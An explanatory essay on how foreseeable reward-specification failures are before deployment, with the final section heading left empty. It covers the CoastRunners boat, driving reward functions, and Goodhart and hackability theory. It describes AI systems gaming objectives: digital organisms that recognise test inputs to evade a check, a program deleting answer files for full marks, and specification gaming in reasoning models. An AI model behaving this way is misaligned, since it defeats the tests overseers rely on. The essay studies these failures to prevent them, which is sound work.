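# How foreseeable objective specification failures in AI systems are before deployment

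## What it means to foresee a specification failure

An objective specification failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does well on the objective its designers wrote down but badly on the one they intended. The written objective may be a formula that awards points during training, a metric, an automatic grader or an instruction in plain English. After such a failure, people often say that anyone could have seen it coming. Whether they are right depends on exactly what someone would have had to predict, and by when. A boat-racing program from 2016 is a good case for examining this.

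### The CoastRunners boat

Many of the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on its actions. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. After many attempts, the agent has a strategy that collects a lot of reward, though it has been given no information about what the reward is for.

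Most people would say the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained with the game's score as its reward. Their team assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

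The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. Designers use proxies because the goal is often hard to measure, or because an agent reaches it so rarely that rewarding it alone would provide too little feedback to learn from. The circling was reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the goal. Many researchers call this specification gaming, and theorists have since formally defined when a proxy can be hacked. Some authors use "reward hacking" only for behaviour during training, but here it also covers behaviour after training.

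The specification failure is the outcome, in which the boat scores high without finishing the race. Such a failure can also occur without a loophole. If the team had used the score to choose between a fast boat and a slower boat that hit more targets, they could have picked the worse racer even if both boats sailed the course as intended.

Some definitions of specification gaming already settle whether it can be foreseen. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the product of a flaw that "the designers did not foresee". Taken literally, this excludes any failure the designers predicted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) instead counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. This definition leaves foreseeability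 open, because a designer can expect a behaviour without intending it.

### Wrong objectives and goal misgeneralisation

The boat's reward was wrong, but a system can also fail when its reward is right. If OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for winning, and had trained it on courses where the finish line always lay to the east, the boat might have learned just to sail east. On a new course with the finish line to the west, it would then have sailed skillfully but away from the finish.

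In goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues describe it, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal, one that fitted the intended goal well enough during training. A common example, given in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learns to go to the end of the level, because in training that nearly always meant getting the coin.

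In practice, one can tell the two problems apart by checking how much reward the system earns while it misbehaves. The circling boat scored higher than human players. By contrast, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. Its total reward fell further and further below zero because the objective was correct and penalised the wrong order.

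It can be hard to tell a wrong objective from goal misgeneralisation. A designer may write down a proxy that works well throughout training and diverges from the goal only afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this case as a wrong reward with similar symptoms. One system can also have both problems. A reviewer who studies a wrong objective before training may be able to spot its flaw, but goal misgeneralisation doesn't come from a flaw in the objective, so the reviewer has to look at the situations that training left out. What follows is mainly about wrong objectives.

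### Four grades of foresight

"They should have predicted it" can refer to at least four kinds of prediction, some much harder to make than others. The table shows what each prediction would have been for the boat.

| Grade | What it predicts | The prediction for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level | That some failure of a given kind will occur | "If we train agents on game scores, some of them will score well without playing the game as intended." |
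| Mechanism-level | Which feature of the objective will cause the trouble | "Targets in CoastRunners come back after a hit and pay again, so a boat can gain points without getting nearer the finish." |
| Instance-level | The particular behaviour | "The boat will circle in the lagoon, hit the same three targets as they reappear, and never finish." |
| Rate | How often the behaviour will occur | "The trained boat will circle in at least 90 races out of 100." |

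The people who trained the boat already had class-level foresight. Their post cites their own paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses the same issue at greater length. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto also warn about it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They advise against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Class-level warnings are of limited use, however, because they apply almost everywhere. Nearly every game score is a proxy for something, and as OpenAI noted, imperfect proxies often work well. If a team rejected every reward open to this objection, it would have very few left to use in training.

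A designer can use a mechanism-level prediction. Anyone who had noticed that the targets reappeared could have rewarded each target only once, or rewarded distance along the course. But noticing this requires studying the environment as well as the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, points out that a reward for collecting items along a path looks sensible until the items respawn. It adds that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon.

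In a small enough environment, a designer can foresee a specification failure with simple arithmetic before training an agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of test environments, includes a miniature version of the boat race. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which carry arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, which gives 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping off an arrow square and back on takes two steps and gives 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is also half a point per step, so the reward does not favor the lap. An agent trained on this reward alone finds the back-and-forth trick, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026).

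The real game was more complicated. To predict the specific failure, someone would have needed to know the shape of the lagoon and how long the targets take to reappear, and to make a good guess about which of many high-scoring tricks would emerge in training. It is not clear how this would have helped, because rewarding each target only once would have stopped the circling in the lagoon and anywhere else on the map.

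OpenAI published the boat's average score but not how often it circled, so nobody can check a prediction of that rate. The rate hardly matters for one boat in one game, but it matters more for language models, which may game a task on some attempts and do it honestly on others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32 and 170 percent. A prediction that such models sometimes game their tasks would have been right about both models in every pair without predicting this increase.

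### Three deadlines

A prediction counts as foresight only if it comes before some date, and there are three natural dates to choose from.

Before training, designers have to imagine or calculate what an agent might do from the reward function, the environment and whatever they know about earlier cases. After training but before release, they can watch what the agent does. After release, users and bystanders discover any failures along with the designers.

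OpenAI's team did not expect the boat to circle, and discovered it only when they trained an agent on an internal benchmark. A discovery like this surprises the designer but counts as foresight for the public, because the developer learns of the flaw before the system reaches anyone. People who agree on these facts can therefore still disagree about whether the failure "was caught in advance."

Incident records do not always distinguish failures found before deployment from those found after. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat case as "Post-deployment", although OpenAI's account describes an internal benchmark. Counting cases by that label would place the boat among the failures that developers missed until after release.

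Examining a trained agent helps only if someone examines the right thing. The boat outscored the humans, so a team that checked only the benchmark number could have passed the second deadline without noticing a problem, even though any recording of a race would have shown it.

### Foreseen, foreseeable and ignored

A failure was foreseen only if someone actually predicted it before the deadline. In the boat case, Clark and Amodei report no prediction more specific than the one about the general class of failure, and they say they had assumed the score would work.

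Whether the failure was foreseeable with reasonable effort is a harder question, because it concerns a review that never took place. There is a fair case that the boat's failure was. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not penalised it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) presented this case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to a University of Toronto class on 24 November 2016, less than four weeks before OpenAI published its post. The slides include a simpler version in which the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent can gain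 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this forever, while it can collect the 100 only once.

A remedy was also in print. Extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal go by the name of shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that they leave the best strategy unchanged if they have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

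Here s is the situation before a move and s′ the situation after it. Φ is any function that gives each situation a number, for instance one that rises as the agent nears the goal, and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, because Φ ends at the value it started from. In Klassen's example, the agent would now lose the 3 points when it stepped back, and it would lose 2 points on each round trip.

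*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) classes the boat's target points as a shaping reward that breaks this condition. The theorem does not fit CoastRunners exactly, because it assumes a correct reward to which the shaping reward is added, and in CoastRunners the target points were the only reward. Still, it suggests a quick check that a reviewer in 2016 could have applied to any game, which is whether the agent can gain reward by going round a loop back to where it started.

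Confirming a suspected failure can also take little work. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning robot whose reward came from a sensor that could not detect dirt under a rug. Before training anything, Osei wrote two simple policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered up dirt averaged a sensor reward of 24.0 and disposed of no dirt, while the one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 units. But Osei had created the loophole on purpose and knew where to look. Someone could likewise have steered the CoastRunners boat around the lagoon by hand and read off the score, but only after thinking to question the targets. Suspecting a failure is the harder part, because the wrong assumptions behind these failures are, according to Krakovna and colleagues,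 more likely to be details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

There are other reasons for caution. Using a game's own score as the reward was the standard convention at the time, as Dharna and colleagues note, and a fair estimate of the effort required has to include the hours reviewers would have spent on games where the score worked fine. Everyone who judges the case now knows how it ended, which risks hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more foreseeable once one knows the outcome. Subject to those reservations, the mechanism looks foreseeable with reasonable effort, although the circling in that particular lagoon does not. The problem was nearly two decades old, and a short session with the game would have shown that the targets came back.

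Sometimes a team foresees a failure and does not act on it. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had pointed out the reappearing targets, and the team had gone ahead because a boat on an internal benchmark could do no harm. The boat's circling would then not be evidence about the limits of prediction, and the decision to go ahead might have been sensible. Where the stakes are higher, such a case is a failure of management. A more thorough search for flaws would not have prevented it, since the team already knew about the flaw.

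## The view that systematic review would have found most failures

Many safety engineers would consider the CoastRunners case ordinary. In their experience, a machine that works as specified and still does harm usually has a gap in its specification, such as a missing requirement or a situation nobody considered. They also think these gaps are of familiar kinds. If so, reviewers who went through a system step by step, asking what could go wrong, would find most of the gaps before anyone switched the system on.

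### Gaps in industrial specifications

*Control*, a chapter of the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a typical case. The pressure of a water supply was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and an alternative supply came into use. Someone isolated the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm from sounding. The designers had used pressure as a proxy for whether water was available. A reviewer who listed the ways the supply could fail, and worked out what the gauge would read in each case, would probably have found the problem.

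Software can have the same kind of gap. *Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, discusses an Airbus whose braking system failed at Warsaw Airport. The inquiry found no errors in the program. The program had followed its specification, which did not cover the rare situation that arose.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, wrote in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She also compared several accidents in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* and found that, although the details differed, the factors behind them were very similar, including complacency about software risk and poor flow of information. This repetition matters to the engineers' argument because a checklist can only cover mistakes that people make more than once.

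The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quantified this claim in *Out of control* (2003), which analyses 34 incidents in which a control system failed. It describes 12 in detail, with consequences including a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and a listing drilling rig, and summarises the other 22. HSE classified each incident's primary cause by the phase of the system's life in which the mistake arose. The percentages below come from a trade notice, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), and the counts are calculated from them.

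| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for 59 percent of these failures, which were therefore in the system before it started operating. HSE judged that people could have anticipated most of the defects, and its summary of the booklet calls them "obvious".

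The way HSE chose the incidents limits what the figures can show. It presents them as case studies meant to raise awareness, not as a random sample. All 34 systems had failed, so the collection leaves out control systems that had equally patchy specifications but ran for years without hurting anyone. The 44 percent is the share of incidents that stemmed from a bad specification, not the share that a review would have listed beforehand. With only 34 incidents, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent, even if they were a random sample. None of the incidents is more recent than 1995, because HSE carried over the analysis from the first edition unchanged.

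A more basic problem is that HSE's analysts already knew how each system had failed when they judged what its designers could have anticipated. Their judgments were therefore open to hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured. Only trials in which analysts list hazards in advance can show how many they catch. Hindsight also affects the label "inadequate specification", because analysts can afterwards attribute almost any accident to a missing requirement, such as "the boat shall not circle", whether or not anyone could have thought of it. According to the abstract of a conference talk published by the IET (2006), a British engineering institution, investigations that blame requirements can mislead because it is often difficult to tell poor requirements from problems elsewhere in development.

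### Accidents with AI systems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that AI safety research concentrates on what the developer controls, such as the reward function and the training conditions, and neglects ordinary engineering work, including specifying the task and validating, integrating and maintaining the system. They think safety problems are often most pronounced at these stages and that engineers can best address them there.

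Two of Raji and Dobbe's cases are fatal car crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe point out that both companies were in effect testing their products in public, so some failures were to be expected. The US National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on inadequate safeguards. Uber's managers could check afterwards what operators had been doing but rarely did, and the operator in Tempe was looking at a phone. Tesla's system monitored how the driver handled the steering wheel, which turned out to be a poor proxy for attention.

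In their third case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a tool based on IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the guidelines for treating lung cancer. Watson would not have changed its predictions based on four cases. No physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the program shut down. A reviewer could have asked at the start how the tool would cope when treatment changed faster than the literature.

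These cases support the claim that failures often come from known kinds of neglect, but they are weaker evidence that reviewing an objective would prevent those failures. Uber's car failed to recognise a pedestrian, which is not a fault in an objective, and the company already had the kind of oversight that a review might have recommended. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety work has to cover operators, managers and the people a system affects. Their evidence shares a weakness with HSE's, because they chose cases to fit known categories of failure and relied on explanations that investigators produced afterwards.

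### Checking a reward before training

A fairer test would give reviewers an objective without telling them whether it had led to a failure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did something close to this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 publications on training driving software by reinforcement learning, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and looked for flaws in the reward functions. They picked ten arbitrarily for detailed analysis. Their method consists of eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

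| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; of these, 8 were in the detailed group and none discussed a guarantee |
| Mismatched preferences | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward function the other | 7 of 9 failed |
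| Undesired risk tolerance | A gamble that scores well and that people would refuse | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained system that earns it more reward | No blatant catastrophes, one milder case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms for the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair penalty that both cover damage to the car | No count |
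| Trial-and-error design | Designers who adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the conditions that end a drive | 9 of 10 |

The second check takes only a few lines of arithmetic. CARLA is a driving simulator, and the paper that introduced it used this reward:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

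Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv the change in speed in km/h, and Δc the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are changes in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the other lane. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives half of a 1 km route and then crashes at 60 km/h, completely wrecked and entirely out of its lane. The parked car scores 0. The other car scores

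500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

The car therefore gains about 501 points by driving off and crashing. The penalty for wrecking it equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

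A completed trip in CARLA earns 1,003 points, so a car that can reach its destination has no incentive to crash on purpose. The trouble starts when it can't do so reliably, and the third check measures how much risk the reward function tolerates. The reviewer works out which mix of safe and crashed trips scores the same, on average, as staying parked. One of the two reward functions that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It gives 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash halfway. If p is the share of successful trips, the break-even point is where

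0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p ≈ 0.83, or about five safe crossings per crash. A car that crashed on every seventh crossing would score higher than one that never moved. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver could score higher by driving than by staying parked.

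This is better evidence of foreseeability than HSE's verdict, because hindsight bias can sway an opinion about what was obvious but not the result of a calculation. Knox and colleagues did not select the reward functions because something had gone wrong, and the first three checks require neither a trained car nor an accident report. The 501 points follow from the formula and a few stated assumptions, so the designers could have done the same calculation before training, and anyone can repeat it.

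The method also works on a draft reward function. When Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward for progress towards the destination, they noticed, without training anything, that a car which always stopped exactly halfway would score the same as one that completed half its trips and cancelled the rest.

To run the checks, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for details missing from nine of the ten papers, and they assumed some route lengths and speeds. The designers would have had most of this information. The checks may also reflect some hindsight, because Knox and colleagues drew on known cases of reward hacking and developed the checks with driving in mind.

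However, a flaw in a reward function need not cause a failure. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained systems. They suggest that designers had removed such loopholes by trial and error, changing the reward when they saw terrible driving. The one learned loophole they identify is mild. A racing car kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, when it could have taken a better line. The seven-out-of-nine result therefore shows that reviewers can find serious flaws with little effort, but it is not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many failures these flaws would have caused.

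Fixing a flaw can also be harder than finding it. The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about a million points to break even at one crash per 1,000 successful trips. With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually as its driving improves.

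### Why designers miss these flaws

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why designers miss flaws like these, which a little arithmetic exposes. In the study, 30 people wrote reward functions. They came from four US research universities, most were PhD students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps, and the aim was for it to spend as many as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

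Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward function that did not encode the task in every layout. One of these functions gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the best strategy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, because the agent can earn 0.3 on most steps by staying at the water and drinking, whereas going for food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

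Most participants (83 percent) judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the faulty reward functions, which fits the engineers' claim that mistakes recur. The check for profitable loops would have exposed the reappearing targets in CoastRunners, and it works here too if the reviewer counts staying in one place as a loop.

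The position of the food and water also mattered. When the two were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions worked, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Like the people who specified the Warsaw braking software, some participants had written a specification that was adequate in easier situations but failed in a harder one.

In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The experiment suggests that trial and error is a poor substitute for analysis. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. In a simulation with 5,196 reward functions, Booth and colleagues also changed how heavily the agent discounted later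 rewards. The rankings of the reward functions before and after one such change were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A designer who watches one agent learn may therefore be seeing the effect of the training settings as much as that of the reward function.

The error rates may not carry over to professional teams, who spend months on a product rather than an hour on a toy problem. Booth and colleagues also knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve, and their grid was small enough for a computer to work out the best strategy under any reward function. Reviewers usually lack both advantages. Those reviewing a real driving system have to choose a few behaviours to compare by hand, such as parking and crashing, and will miss any flaw that those comparisons do not expose.

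## The view that only the kind of failure can be foreseen

A reviewer who compares parking with crashing checks two behaviours, while a learning algorithm may try millions. Because of this difference, many researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, are confident that designers can foresee the kind of failure but pessimistic about foreseeing anything more specific. They expect strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy to go wrong somewhere, but they doubt that a designer can say where without searching as well as the algorithm does.

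### Goodhart's law

The idea has roots in a 1975 article on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied it to an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If a designer notices that the robot gets more cleaning done when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach, the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

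Some forms of the problem are easier to anticipate than others. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional form, the proxy is only imprecise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate probably won't be the best player, but a coach who knows how loosely height and skill are related can allow for that. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because strong optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

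In the causal form, the proxy and the goal rise together only because something else raises both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that grades answers and has learned to favour long ones, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, the system manipulates the proxy. The models in the study were too weak to do this, but the paper predicted that stronger models would be able to, and warned that its numerical trends might then break down.

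Goodhart's law does not always hold. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how the error, the gap between the measure and the goal, is distributed, and especially on how often very large errors occur. When they are common enough, the highest scores may come mostly from error, and pushing the score higher can be useless or even harmful. To apply this result, a designer would need to know how large the errors become in situations nobody has seen yet.

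### Unforeseen maxima

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how an objective can favour an option its designer never considered. Suppose U is the objective as written and V is what the designer actually values. Of the options the designer thinks of, a scores highest on U. Since a is also good according to V, building an AI that maximises U seems like a good idea. But the AI can choose from more options than the designer thought of, and one of these, b, has U(b) > U(a) and a much lower V.

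Yudkowsky's main example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected it to do science and make art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the AI saw the key, and would then compress to almost nothing.

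Designers may miss such options because people tend to look for normal plans that they would like. Experts also take a lot for granted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by repeatedly copying the high scorers with random changes. In one story, this produced a lens system that scored twice as well as earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues suggest that experts find such solutions so ridiculous that they do not think to exclude them.

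The Schmidhuber story also counts against the strongest version of the alignment researchers' view, because a member of the audience found the flaw without running anything. To show that an objective is flawed, a reviewer needs to find only one achievable behaviour that is bad and scores higher than the intended one, even if it isn't the highest-scoring behaviour of all. Knox and colleagues did this by comparing a parked car with a crashed one. A reviewer would have to search as well as the optimiser only if the aim were to show that no such behaviour exists.

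### Fixing one failure at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why adding a penalty for a flaw may not be enough to fix it. If the penalty rules out the best-scoring behaviour, the next best may be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. In the article's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and discover that it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise that, it plans to use cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it plans to invent a new one. Later it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the underlying reason, which is that the banned behaviour probably scored highly.

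Something similar happened in practice when Krcah, one of the researchers in Lehman and colleagues' collection, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced small creatures that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air.

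Another researcher, Charles Ofria, needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, while studying how they cope with frequent mutations. He first tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stopped replicating during it. When he randomised the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. His third attempt worked: he tracked replication rates in the main environment and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

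Repeated patching can therefore succeed, and in a small enough world a designer can get it right the first time. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where one can check every square. The cleaning robot that Osei built is another. Each piece of dirt that registers as gone from the sensor has been covered with a rug, taken to the bin, or picked up and never delivered. Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for failing to deliver it, and proved that

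sensor reward = dirt delivered + penalised events

for every possible policy, with the sensor reward measured as the improvement since the start. No other exploit remained to be found. A robot trained with the penalty stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, where one trained without it had delivered none.

A commenter named Paul raised a different objection below the Arbital article. He argued that maximising an explicit goal while penalising bad solutions one by one "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so reasonable people would explore other designs. Developers have nevertheless used this approach. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list repeated patching of environments and rewards among the methods for dealing with reward hacking when training language models.

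### What the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Neither collection counts the projects in which a proxy worked, so they show how varied these failures are but not how common.

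These examples are also weak evidence that nobody could have predicted the failures. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, and add that many computer programs have to be run before anyone can know the result. This general point is true, but it doesn't show that any particular failure was unpredictable.

Some of the failures in the anecdotes look easier to foresee than others. In one, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the repaired program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. A tester who asked whether the output still contained the original numbers would have caught this. In another experiment with the same system, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the grader then gave every candidate full marks. To predict that, someone would have had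 to know how the grader treated missing files and suspect that a program might delete them.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. A reward function that worked well with last year's agent may therefore fail with this year's, even if nobody has changed it.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the general warning a mathematical form. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

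J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.) A proxy that is informative but imperfect is therefore always hackable over this set.

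A variation on their household robot example shows why. The house has three rooms, and each day the robot chooses one of three routines. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, while the proxy gives 1 point if the whole house is clean and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean two rooms | 2 | 0 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

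If these are the only policies, the pair is unhackable, because no switch raises one reward and lowers the other. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin each day, choosing A for heads and C for tails. This earns an average of 1.5 points of true reward and 0.5 points of proxy reward. Switching from B to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

The designer could try to fix this by giving x points for two clean rooms. A robot that chooses A with probability p, and C otherwise, earns 3p in true reward and p in proxy reward. The owner finds this policy as good as B when p = 2/3, but its proxy reward equals B's when p = x. If x is not 2/3, the two rewards rank this policy and B in opposite orders for every p between x and 2/3. If x is 2/3, the proxy is the true reward divided by three.

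The same thing happens in larger environments because a policy's score is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, counting later occasions less if the designer discounts them. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one is constant, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that score close to the maximum, and among policies that are almost free of randomness. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but informative unhackable proxy always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this exception by proving that its corrected reward is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies.

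The theorem doesn't identify the exploit or show that training will reach it. In the table, policy A has the highest proxy reward and is also the best for the owner, so an agent that optimised this hackable proxy perfectly would clean the whole house. The disagreement between the proxy and what the owner wants can also be tiny. With x = 0.66, a switch from a random policy to B that raises the proxy reward never makes the owner worse off, and the worst switch in the other direction loses the owner less than 0.02 of a room.

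Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition even counts cases in which a policy does something very good that the proxy fails to reward, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely. They also cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

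### How much a designer would have to specify

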